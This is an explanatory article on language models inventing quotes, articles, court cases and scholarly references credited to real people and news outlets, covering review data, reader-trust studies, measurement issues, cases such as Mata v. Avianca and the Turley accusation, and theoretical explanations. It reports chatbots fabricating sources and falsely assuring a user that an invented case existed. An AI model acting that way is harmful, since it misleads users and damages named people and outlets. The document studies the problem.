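# False attribution by language models: invented quotes, articles and references credited to real people and news outlets

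## What false attribution is and how it differs from ordinary confabulation

A language model makes a false attribution when it credits words, findings or publications to a named source that did not produce them. A chatbot may attribute a quotation to a politician who never said it, link to an article that the named newspaper never published, or cite a nonexistent scientific paper under the names of real scientists. Public chatbots have done this since they were first released, and by 2025 and 2026 their false attributions were appearing in newspapers, books and scientific papers.

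A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A procedure called decoding then picks one token to add to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of writing. When a model answers *from memory*, it uses only what it learned in training. With *retrieval*, software first fetches documents, for example through a web search, and adds them to the model's input.

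Both ways of answering can produce fluent text that is false or unsupported but reads as fact. This is *confabulation*, which most researchers call hallucination. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, define it as "the production of plausible but unsupported statements". A model generates names and quotation marks as it does any other text, by predicting probable tokens, and nothing in the basic procedure checks a quotation against what anyone said.

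### The parts of an attribution

An attribution consists of some content, a source, and a relation between them, such as "said", "wrote" or "published". "The minister said the deal was fair" has all three. A sentence followed by a link is also an attribution, with the relation implied, because readers assume the linked page contains what the sentence states. An attribution is true if the source has that relation to the content, and false otherwise, whether or not the content itself is true.

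Most types of false attribution can be distinguished by which part of the attribution is wrong. Many examples come from a mid-2025 review by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters reviewed more than 3,000 answers to news questions from four AI assistants (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity). The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the errors into numbered categories and has a separate chapter on direct quotes.

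Its first category is the fabricated quote, which appears in no source. One Gemini answer described Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian prime minister, as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", in quotation marks, but the evaluators could not find the phrase in the cited source. The second category is the altered quote, which changes the wording of a real one. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, called the American tariffs "a very stupid thing to do", which ChatGPT quoted as "stupid trade war". Several news outlets had already shortened the remark in the same way, so the mistake probably came from the press. The third category is a quote with the wrong speaker or a misleading description of the speaker. Yulia Svyrydenko, a Ukrainian minister, called a minerals deal "balanced and fair", but ChatGPT attributed the words to President Zelensky, although the article it cited named the minister. Attributing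 real content to the wrong person or publication is called *misattribution*.

The last quote category covers answers that reproduce a source's exact words without quotation marks, so readers cannot tell copying from paraphrase. This is missing attribution, which needs a different remedy from false attribution.

Outside the chapter on quotes, the toolkit has a category for links to pages that never existed. Gemini's answers, for example, contained addresses of articles that NRK, the Norwegian broadcaster, never published. These links attribute invented work to a real source, and the scholarly equivalent is a reference to a nonexistent paper. Sometimes the organization is real but the person is invented. Journalists have quoted made-up staff of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group. A model can also cite a real page that does not support its claim. Perplexity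 said that the German news site Tagesschau "describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal", but the cited article contains no such description. A model can also wrongly say that a publisher has not covered a subject, as Perplexity did when it told a user that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had nothing on a subject that RTP had covered.

Errors in the relation between source and content are easy to overlook because both can be correct. News organisations constantly report claims that they do not make themselves. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics when SVT had only reported the criticism, an error that SVT's evaluator called "deeply troubling". The Belgian broadcaster RTBF made a similar but milder complaint that answers presented news agency dispatches as RTBF's own reporting.

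False attribution in the proper sense requires a user who wanted a real source and an output that presented an invented connection to a real person or news outlet as genuine. The term excludes deliberate deception by a person, such as using AI to pose as a journalist or invent quotes from an opponent. It also excludes requested fiction, such as a parody press release or a short story in which a real senator gives a speech.

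### True claims with false sources

The content and the attribution can each be true or false, so there are four possible combinations. The EBU toolkit has an example of each.

| | The attribution is true | The attribution is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The content is true** | Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London, said that climate change has increased the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles. | Copilot's answer credited the same finding to "an analysis by ZDFheute", the news service of the German broadcaster ZDF. |
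| **The content is false** | Copilot's answer gave NATO 30 members and correctly cited a 2023 story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC. By then the alliance had 32. | ChatGPT's answer linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Neither the article nor a policy of that name exists. |

Errors in the top right cell are easy to miss. A fact-checker who looks only at whether climate change raises fire risk will pass Copilot's sentence, even though it credits ZDF with an analysis that ZDF did not carry out. The bottom left cell shows that correct citation does not guarantee accuracy, since a model can faithfully report an outdated article and still mislead the reader.

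Quotations of opinion do not fit the table well. Nobody can mark "balanced and fair" as true or false, as they could a claim about the number of NATO members. The only hard fact in such a sentence is who said it, so if the sentence names the wrong speaker, it gets no facts right.

### A failure of its own, or confabulation about sources?

False attribution arguably deserves separate treatment because it borrows someone else's credibility. An unattributed claim in a chatbot's answer is backed only by the chatbot's reputation, but adding "according to the BBC" gives it the credibility that the BBC's journalists have built over a century.

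False attribution can also harm the person or outlet it names, whereas an ordinary error, such as getting a mountain's height wrong, harms nobody in particular. The EBU researchers point out that a verbatim quote can bring legal liability and that readers expect it to be far more exact than a paraphrase. NRK worried that dead links to invented articles on polarising topics would lead its readers to conclude that it had quietly removed the articles.

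False attribution is also harder to check than an ordinary factual error. Chatbot users are usually advised to look at the sources. When a chatbot misstates a fact but cites a real source, a careful reader who follows the citation will find the mistake. An invented source makes the claim look just as verifiable, but a reader who tries to verify it has to show that the source doesn't exist, which takes much longer than confirming that a real one does.

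Research on reporting tasks adds some support. Hagar and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents on the American legal fight over TikTok, asked questions of varying precision, and classified the errors with an existing taxonomy of hallucinations. Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one error, and almost every error fell into the taxonomy's "miscellaneous" category. Several were fabricated quotations, but a more common fault was what they call attribution drift, in which, for example, a senator's opinion from a hearing was restated as fact without naming the senator. A single annotator coded a small sample on one topic, so the rates mean little. The large share of "miscellaneous" errors is more informative, because it suggests that the people who designed lists of confabulations were not thinking about who said what.

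The opposing view, which is simpler and has much to support it, is that false attribution is ordinary confabulation. "Zelensky called the deal balanced and fair" is a false factual statement about Zelensky, and the model generated it in the same way that it would generate a wrong date. In an early test of chatbots on the news, the Reuters Institute, a research centre for journalism at Oxford, found that about 3% of ChatGPT's outputs credited an outlet with a real headline that existed only on another outlet's site. It treated the misattribution, though not the story, as a possible form of hallucination. The EBU itself classifies quote errors under accuracy. Harm to a named person doesn't make false attribution a special kind of error either, since an invented criminal record badly harms its subject and need not cite anyone. On this view, Hagar and colleagues found that a taxonomy lacked a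 few categories, and the right response is to add them, as they propose.

Much of this dispute is about definitions, but evidence can bear on parts of it. If false attribution is only confabulation about sources, its rate should rise and fall with that of other confabulation. Training that halves the rate of wrong facts should also roughly halve the rate of wrong sources, and a remedy for either should reduce both. A model that kept improving on facts but still attached the wrong names to them would be strong evidence against this view, as would a remedy that fixed quotations but left other errors unchanged.

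The other test is whether a source changes how much readers believe the rest of the answer. If it does, a false source has an effect that a wrong date does not. Otherwise, it should do about as much harm as any other false detail.

Whatever the cause turns out to be, an evaluation that scores only whether the content is true will miss every case in the table's top right cell, where the content is true but the attribution is false.

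### What readers do with a citation

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-generated search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults, on nine questions ranging from gun control to vaccine schedules. Some participants saw the answers with reference links and some without. Among those who got links, the researchers randomised whether the references were valid or were broken, invalid or hallucinated. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and reported whether they would share it with a friend. References raised both trust and willingness to share, and it made no difference whether they were valid.

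An earlier experiment had slightly more hopeful results. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ten questions of their own on a website that passed them to ChatGPT. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants these were the top web search results for the answer, and for others they were links drawn at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. But they trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, which conflicts with Li and Aral's result.

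The most likely explanation is that the bad citations were of different kinds. A link taken from someone else's question often looks off topic once the reader can see its address, while a reference that a model invents tends to look exactly like the one the reader hoped to find. If so, Li and Aral's result is the better guide to false attribution.

Ding and colleagues also recorded whether people checked citations, counting a check whenever someone held the mouse over a citation to see its address. People did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10%. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference well within chance). Checking may have removed the unearned trust, or the people who checked may already have been suspicious, and the data are not enough to determine which.

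People say they check more often than that. In the six-country survey behind the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), about a third of those who see AI-generated search answers said they consistently click through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never do. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Copilot inside a web browser. Citations made the participants trust its answers more but didn't make them feel they needed to check. Those who did check often went to the same sites that Copilot had already used.

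Votes on competing answers suggest the same thing, at least for the general public. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from a website of the same name, where users see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength and treats the log-odds of a win as the difference between two strengths, and added terms for features of the answers. For a subset of about 800 conversations, they also used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported its claim. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Either figure means the odds of winning were roughly a third higher for each unit of the normalised difference, so irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an advantage as supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues stress that this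 is only a correlation.

Specialists behave differently. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar site where researchers judge answers to scientific questions, voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of those comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They found that more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points per standard deviation, while a wider spread of sources raised it by 1.8. In a second, much smaller set of comparisons, expert judges also marked down answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. These specialists had the cited sources available and knew the field. Most people who ask a chatbot about the news may have the sources but lack that knowledge.

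A larger and newer experiment gives reason to rely less on trust ratings. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested source labels and several ways of displaying the chatbot's confidence on 5,151 people, with questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The effects on trust were small, and they vanished once participants learned whether the answer was correct, something readers outside an experiment are not told.

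People's trust in an AI answer seems to depend on which source it cites, as well as on whether it cites one. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for AOP, a publishers' body. Over 90% of respondents trusted the answer when they completely trusted the cited source, compared with around 10% when they completely distrusted it. Publishers have an interest in that result, and it is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if attaching a trusted name to a claim makes people more likely to believe it. In the same survey, 37% did not realise that AI tools can fabricate information or sources.

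False attribution can also damage the credibility of the source it names. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) cites a BBC survey in which 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) gives further figures from that survey of 2,000 people in the UK. It reports that 35% instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news, and 23% said that news providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name. Respondents were considering a hypothetical case and may be more forgiving or forgetful in practice. The survey also asked about errors in general, not false attribution specifically.

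Overall, the evidence from readers favours treating a false source as more than just another wrong detail. An important gap is that these experiments varied links and references, and none compared an invented quote from a real person with the same false claim on its own.

### How to count it

Researchers use several measures, and an answer can pass one and fail another. The *existence rate* is the share of cited works that researchers can confirm exist. *Verbatim compliance* is the share of quotes that appear word for word in the cited source. Researchers separately check whether the person named said the quoted words. *Support* measures whether the cited passage backs the claim attached to it.

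The quote that ChatGPT's answer attributed to Zelensky was real and accurately worded, but he was not the speaker. Perplexity made the opposite error in an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. Sharon Graham, the head of the Unite union, had spoken of "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation", but the answer quoted her as saying "drastic pay reductions" without "any compensation". The speaker is right and the meaning is close, so the quote might well pass a test of support. It fails the test of verbatim compliance, which is the one that matters for words in quotation marks.

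The choice of denominator matters just as much. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 40 contain quotes, 160 in all. Reviewers find 12 fabricated or altered quotes, spread over 8 answers. Assistant B, in the second column, rarely quotes anybody.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 100 |
| Answers containing a quote | 40 | 10 |
| Quotes | 160 | 16 |
| Answers with at least one bad quote | 8 | 4 |
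| Bad quotes | 12 | 4 |
| **Bad answers, share of all answers** | 8% | 4% |
| **Bad answers, share of answers containing a quote** | 20% | 40% |
| **Bad quotes, share of all quotes** | 7.5% | 25% |

A's three rates are all correct and describe the same 100 answers. B looks twice as safe as A by the first rate but twice as dangerous by the second. A user who wants to know how often an answer will mislead needs the first rate, while a reporter about to copy a quotation into a story needs the third.

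Bad quotes also cluster within answers, which widens the gap between the per-answer and per-quote rates. Perplexity's answer about the Birmingham strike contained two fabricated quotes besides the altered one, so it counts as one bad answer but three bad quotes.

Published figures on quotation errors are easy to confuse. MediaPost, a trade news site, reported from the BBC's first study that 13% of quotes sourced from BBC articles were altered or absent from the article. The EBU found significant problems with quotes in 12% of the answers that contained any, which is under 5% of all the answers reviewed. The first figure is a share of quotes and the second is a share of answers, so we can't compare them to tell whether assistants got better or worse at quoting between the two studies.

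## 2022 and 2023: chatbots answering from memory invent articles, court cases and references

The first public chatbots mostly answered from memory. People discovered their false attributions one at a time, usually when someone looked for a source and could not find it.

### Galactica's papers

In November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Meta published an online demonstration of a model called Galactica. Meta built it with Papers with Code, a community that shares machine-learning research, and trained it on 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts. Scientists could ask it to summarise research, write articles and suggest citations.

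The model introduced in *Galactica* (2022) was designed to cite papers from memory. The researchers gave it a phrase such as "In this paper we use ResNet method", followed by a marker that opens a reference, and checked whether it named the paper that introduced the method. The largest version was right for 51.9% of 644 machine-learning concepts and 69.1% of 110 concepts from other fields. When asked to supply the missing reference in 1,869 passages from real papers, it was right 36.6% of the time. The best search-based systems scored 30.9%, 17.3% and 8.2% on the same three tests.

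Those scores, on which memory appeared to beat search, count all wrong answers the same, whether the paper named is unsuitable or doesn't exist. A model that writes the reference itself can make either mistake. Returning an unsuitable paper is the only one a search system can make, because it picks from an index of real papers.

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, soon found examples. AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science* reported that he asked how to estimate realistic 3D avatars of clothed people from a single image or video. Galactica answered with a nonexistent paper, and a matching code repository, credited to Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta. It also produced an abstract for a nonexistent paper credited to Thiemo Alldieck, a real researcher at Google. Black could spot the inventions because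 he was testing the model on subjects he knew. He predicted that both men would be cited for papers they had not written, and that other scientists would repeat those citations in real papers.

Meta took the demonstration down after three days, according to VentureBeat (2023). Its defenders pointed out that every output carried a warning about hallucinated text. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the model to a driving assistant in a car, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). In a comment reposted by Willison (2023), Ross Taylor, from the eight-person team behind Galactica, later admitted that they had released a base model without checks. He also complained that journalists had queried it outside its domain. That complaint does not apply to Black's question, which was the sort of thing a scientist would ask a model for science.

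### The Guardian articles that nobody wrote

In early 2023 a researcher asked ChatGPT for articles on a subject. One reference it gave was to an article in the British newspaper *The Guardian*, apparently written a few years earlier by one of the paper's reporters. The researcher could not find the article and asked the newspaper for help.

The newspaper asked the reporter, who did not remember writing the article but could not rule it out. Chris Moran, *The Guardian*'s head of editorial innovation, made the case public that April. In a passage quoted in MediaPost's *Fake 'Guardian' Article Attributed To ChatGPT, Publication Forms AI Working Group*, Moran wrote that the article's existence "seemed believable to the person who absolutely hadn't written it". A reporter who has covered one subject for years cannot remember every article, and the invented headlines Tobitt describes in *Generative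 AI and The Guardian* appeared under the names of journalists "on the correct beats".

Staff at *The Guardian* searched the archives and even the lists of deleted stories before they concluded that the article had never existed. Failing to find the headline on the website was not enough, because newspapers change headlines and sometimes withdraw stories. Outsiders have no access to a newspaper's list of deletions, so they cannot tell an invented article from a withdrawn one. Soon afterwards a student asked the archive team about another missing article by a named journalist, and the team found no trace of that one either.

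Moran thought invented sources were worse for a newspaper than other invented facts, because its journalists' names add weight to what he called a "persuasively written fantasy". Futurism reported that he also feared the invented sources would feed conspiracy theories about articles on sensitive issues being mysteriously removed. NRK, the Norwegian broadcaster, raised the same worry about dead links two years later.

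Both queries came from people who had tried to read the article. Anyone who trusted the reference had no reason to write to *The Guardian*, so the paper could not tell how many such articles ChatGPT had made up. Others found similar fabrications that spring. Futurism describes an Insider journalist who contacted the AI researcher Kate Crawford because ChatGPT had named her as a leading critic of the podcaster Lex Fridman. ChatGPT had provided links and citations that Crawford said were fabricated. Journalists at *USA Today* found that ChatGPT had cited nonexistent studies saying that access to guns does not raise the risk of child mortality.

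### An accusation with a newspaper behind it

A false attribution the same spring could have done much more harm than the *Guardian* references, which wasted people's time. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, was researching what chatbots say about people and asked ChatGPT for a list of legal scholars who had sexually harassed someone. The list included Jonathan Turley, another law professor. According to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023), ChatGPT wrote that Turley had made sexually suggestive comments to a student and tried to touch her on a class trip to Alaska, and cited a March 2018 article in the *Post* as the source.

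Turley heard about the answer by email and could easily refute almost every detail. It placed him at Georgetown University, but he teaches at George Washington University. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?* reported that he had never taken students to Alaska or anywhere else, and that nobody had accused him of harassing a student. The *Post* had never published the article.

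The College Fix reproduced the answer's wording, which gave an exact date, 21 March 2018, and a fabricated quote attributed to the *Post*. That quote contained a second fabricated quote, from a supposed legal complaint. In an account that 404 Media quotes, Turley objected both to the article that nobody had written and to the statement that the newspaper had never made.

The accusation and its source were both false, but the date, the quotation and the *Post*'s name made the accusation look as if reporters and lawyers had already checked it.

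### Mata v. Avianca

The best documented early case began when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was "like a super search engine".

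According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and the answer discussed the law in general terms without citing any cases. He then asked it to "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and the judge wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

ChatGPT invented six of the opinions submitted to the court. It attributed them to two federal appeals courts, a federal trial court and state appeals courts in Illinois, Texas and Georgia. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named three real judges as its panel, one of whom sits on a different court. It also cited a real Supreme Court decision, *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, for a quotation that does not appear in it. Another, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent.

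Avianca's lawyers reported within two weeks that they could not find most of the cases. Proving that a case did not exist was much easier than it had been for *The Guardian* to prove that an article did not, because an American court opinion normally has a docket number and a volume and page in a published series. Castel looked up the docket number and the citation given for *Varghese* and found that both belonged to other cases. The clerk of the appeals court confirmed that no party named Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010.

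Schwartz did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May, just over twelve weeks after the filing. He had searched for *Varghese* himself without finding it, and testified that he had assumed the case was unpublished or hard to get. When he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on the two main legal databases, Westlaw and LexisNexis. When the court ordered copies of the opinions, the lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also generated.

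In June 2023 Castel imposed a $5,000 fine on Schwartz, his firm and a colleague who had signed the papers. He wrote that the matter would have looked quite different if they had told the truth when Avianca first questioned the cases. Among the harms, he listed damage to the reputations of the judges and courts "falsely invoked as authors of the bogus opinions", and he ordered the lawyers to send each of those judges a letter with the fake opinion attached.

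### The first counts

These cases proved that chatbots invented sources, but could not show how often. Most researchers who wanted to measure the rate studied scholarly references. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, proposed using them as a "model organism", as biologists use fruit flies, because invented references are common and easy to recognise. They are easy to recognise because real papers usually have distinctive titles, which publishers want search engines to find. Agrawal and colleagues had several models list five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched the web for each exact title. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search at least 99 times. The method takes little work, but it checks only titles, so it would miss a real title listed under the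 wrong author's name.

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, checked more references by hand. In April 2023 they had GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and the newer GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the economic effects of Brexit. The prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. They looked for all 636 references in library catalogues, databases and publishers' websites, and counted a work as real if its title and authors both roughly matched.

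| Type of work | GPT-3.5: references | GPT-3.5: fabricated | GPT-4: references | GPT-4: fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 128 | 73% | 255 | 18% |
| Books | 78 | 23% | 126 | 8% |
| Book chapters | 10 | 70% | 23 | 70% |
| Websites | 6 | 50% | 10 | 10% |
| **All** | **222** | **55%** | **414** | **18%** |

GPT-4 was plainly better, but it cited nearly twice as many works, so the number of fabricated references per review fell less sharply than the percentage, from about 2.9 to 1.8. Of the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had a wrong date, page number, author or other substantive detail. Overall, about 26% of GPT-3.5's references were real and free of such errors, compared with about 62% of GPT-4's.

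The fabricated references were hard to recognise because most of their parts were real. Only 2% of the fabricated articles were credited to a journal that did not exist. In another 2023 test, on medical questions, ChatGPT fabricated 41 of its 59 references, and most of the 41 used the names of people who had published on relevant subjects. *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature* gives an example from migraine research. ChatGPT credited Bendtsen and Jensen, two headache specialists, with a trial of the drug clomipramine and summarised its results in 39 patients. The trial does not exist, and the identification number ChatGPT gave for it in PubMed, the main medical database, belongs to an article that is not about headaches.

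Walters and Wilder list six earlier counts of how often chatbots invented references. The rates range from 17% to 94%, though the highest comes from only 18 references in geography. Across all six counts, 51% of 732 references were invented.

Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) reported a medical count from the same year in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*. They took 11 published reviews of treatments for a common shoulder injury and asked chatbots to find trials that met the same criteria. By their count, 39.6% of GPT-3.5's references were hallucinated, 28.6% of GPT-4's and 91.4% of those from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They called a reference hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong, so their figures are not directly comparable with Walters and Wilder's. They also tried each request with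 and without asking for a minimum number of papers and kept whichever version produced more results, which may have favoured answers padded with invented references.

### Two expected cures

Many observers thought the problem would be short-lived. Some hoped better models would fix it. The Galactica team had found that accuracy rose with model size, and GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5. The economist Joy Buchanan, in *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations*, expected a quick solution because the errors were so blatant and easy to catch.

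Others expected search to stop chatbots from inventing references. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, recalls thinking in late 2022 that retrieval should reduce or even eliminate references to nonexistent papers. *An Interdisciplinary Outlook on Large Language Models for Scientific Research* (2023) named Bard among the tools that were already overcoming the problem. But when Chelli and colleagues tested the July 2023 version of Bard, it had by far the highest rate of invented references among the three chatbots. Internet access evidently did not guarantee that a chatbot's references came from the internet. Moran feared that search would spread the problem, since people expect a search engine to give definitive answers.

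Newer models invent fewer references, though *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* still found that 195 of 2,736 references were fabricated. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), looking back at Galactica, argues that training on more science makes a model more fluent without making each statement more reliable, and that software should retrieve references from databases instead of letting a model write them.

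The early counts measured only part of the problem. Researchers asked chatbots for references, often with a minimum number, and checked whether the works existed. These requests resembled what Schwartz did, but the results give little indication of how often a chatbot cites a false source when nobody has asked for one. Walters and Wilder also did not check whether the real works supported the sentences that cited them.

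These counts also left out quotations, though both the Turley and Avianca cases involved invented quotes. A quote is harder to check than a reference because it may come from a speech or radio interview that no catalogue lists. Moran told Tobitt that even when *Guardian* staff gave a model a text and asked for a verbatim quote from it, the model would occasionally make one up.

The counts also covered only the chatbots' answers. Pumarola and *The Guardian* were concerned with how many inventions people would believe and repeat. That depends on how often users ask for sources and whether they check them. Researchers later looked for nonexistent references in published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 in the scientific literature for 2025 alone.

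## 2023 to 2026: explanations of why a model invents a source

Most explanations of invented sources start from the fact that a language model learns to produce a convincing citation much more easily than it learns who wrote what. Its training data contains millions of examples of the form of a quotation or a reference. Most particular pairings, such as a sentence with its speaker or a title with its authors, appear far less often, and some appear only once.

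### How real parts make a false reference

Suppose someone asks a chatbot with no search tool for a newspaper article about a planned dam. After the words "an article in", the most probable continuations are newspapers that often cover dams, such as *The Guardian*. Once the model has generated that name, the most probable bylines are those of the paper's environment reporters. The most probable years are those in which the chosen reporter was writing, and the most probable headline uses words common in environmental reporting. If each of these four choices had a probability of 30%, the whole combination would have a probability of under 1%. Other combinations might be no more probable, but the model has to pick something at every step, and the reader sees a complete reference with no sign of how improbable it was. This could be how ChatGPT came to credit *Guardian* reporters with invented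 articles on subjects they covered.

A model could in principle stop partway through an invented reference, but Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that writers seldom follow half a statement with "actually never mind, I have no idea", so training makes this improbable. They do not think that generating one token at a time is itself the fault, because any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for each next token. A model with the right probabilities would therefore produce true references token by token.

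Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined a reference that GPT-4.1 invented when asked for papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by their purchases. The journal and two of the four authors were real, and the title began like a real one, but the rest of the title and the page numbers were made up. Agrawal and colleagues also found composite titles. One invented title, "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing", could have combined two real titles, one about grid computing and one about cloud computing. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes similar recombinations, including author lists made up of surnames common in the field.

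Niimi checked 100 computer science references from GPT-4.1 by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 17 matched no known paper, and 68 matched a real paper but got some of its details wrong. The model's references were more accurate for papers that had been cited more often. Accuracy began to climb at around 90 citations, and beyond about 1,200 the model reproduced a paper's bibliographic details almost word for word.

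Models are particularly bad at recalling authors' names. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine open models generate 108,000 computer science references from memory and checked each part separately. When they requested 15 references at a time, the models got the authors right in 3% to 13% of cases and the title in 11% to 40%. Qwen2.5-32B, which recalled titles best, must have given the wrong authors for a correct title in at least 27% of its references. Niimi found that first authors were among the details GPT-4.1 remembered best, so many of these errors are probably in the names after the first.

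Training also does little to connect a fact with the document it came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, blame this for unreliable citations. They wrote 100,000 synthetic documents about fictitious people, gave each an identifier, and trained a model to answer questions with the identifier of the supporting document. It did this reasonably well, even for documents that had not appeared in its practice questions. Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence, and the researchers found that when the model could draw on the neighbouring documents, it linked identifiers to the wrong text.

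### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala asked how often a model must generate falsehoods even if everything in its training data is true. They considered *arbitrary* facts, which no rule can predict, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. Often, no rule can predict who said a particular sentence either.

Kalai and Vempala use the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method for estimating how much of a population is missing from a sample. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the quotations in a large pile of newspapers appear only once, then about a fifth of the quotations in the next newspaper will be new to someone who has read the whole pile. Kalai and Vempala call this share the monofact estimate.

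They combine it with *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if the statements it generates with a given probability occur in real text with that same probability on average. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, pushes the model towards calibration.

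If a fifth of real quotations are missing from the training data, a calibrated model will give roughly a fifth of its probability to quotations it has never seen. It cannot tell which of those are real, and there are vastly more false pairings of words and speaker than true ones. Nearly all of that fifth therefore goes to false attributions. Under certain assumptions, and for at least 99% of possible training sets, Kalai and Vempala proved that

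hallucination rate ≥ monofact estimate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where *n* is the number of training documents, each containing at most one fact, and miscalibration runs from 0 for a calibrated model up to 1. The following invented counts show how it works for a billion documents with one quotation each.

| How often a pairing of words and speaker occurs | Number of pairings | Quotations they account for |
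|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 20 million | 600 million |
| 4 times | 50 million | 200 million |
| Once | 200 million | 200 million |
| **All** | **270 million** | **1 billion** |

The monofact estimate is the 200 million pairings that occur once divided by the billion quotations, or 20%. These make up about 74% of the distinct pairings. If there are 100,000 plausible false pairings for every real one, the third term is 0.3% and the last is about 0.02%. A perfectly calibrated model would falsely attribute at least 19.7% of the quotations it generated. For a model with a miscalibration of 0.2, the bound would fall below zero and no longer imply any false attributions.

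The simplest version of the theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely, which is doubtful for quotations, since a remark about interest rates probably came from a banker or a politician. Kalai and Vempala allow for this by multiplying the third term by a factor that reflects how much likelier the most likely unseen statement is than the average one. In the example, a factor of 70 would be enough to reduce the bound to zero. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the result, which assumes less about the probabilities of unseen facts, has an error term that grows with the training set until the bound guarantees nothing.

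Kalai and Vempala open their paper with the example of article titles that models invent, but conclude that the theorem does not explain these inventions. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several indexes, so few references occur only once. They suggest that models may lack the capacity to store all those titles. Niimi's results fit that suggestion, because GPT-4.1 garbled the details of papers with dozens of citations.

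The theorem probably applies better to quotations. A remark at a council meeting may appear in only one local newspaper. A remark in a news agency report appears in hundreds of places, but developers try to remove duplicates from training data, which would leave the model fewer copies.

### Telling valid statements from errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument beyond arbitrary facts. They argued that generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them, so a model whose probabilities do not separate true statements from false ones will generate some false ones.

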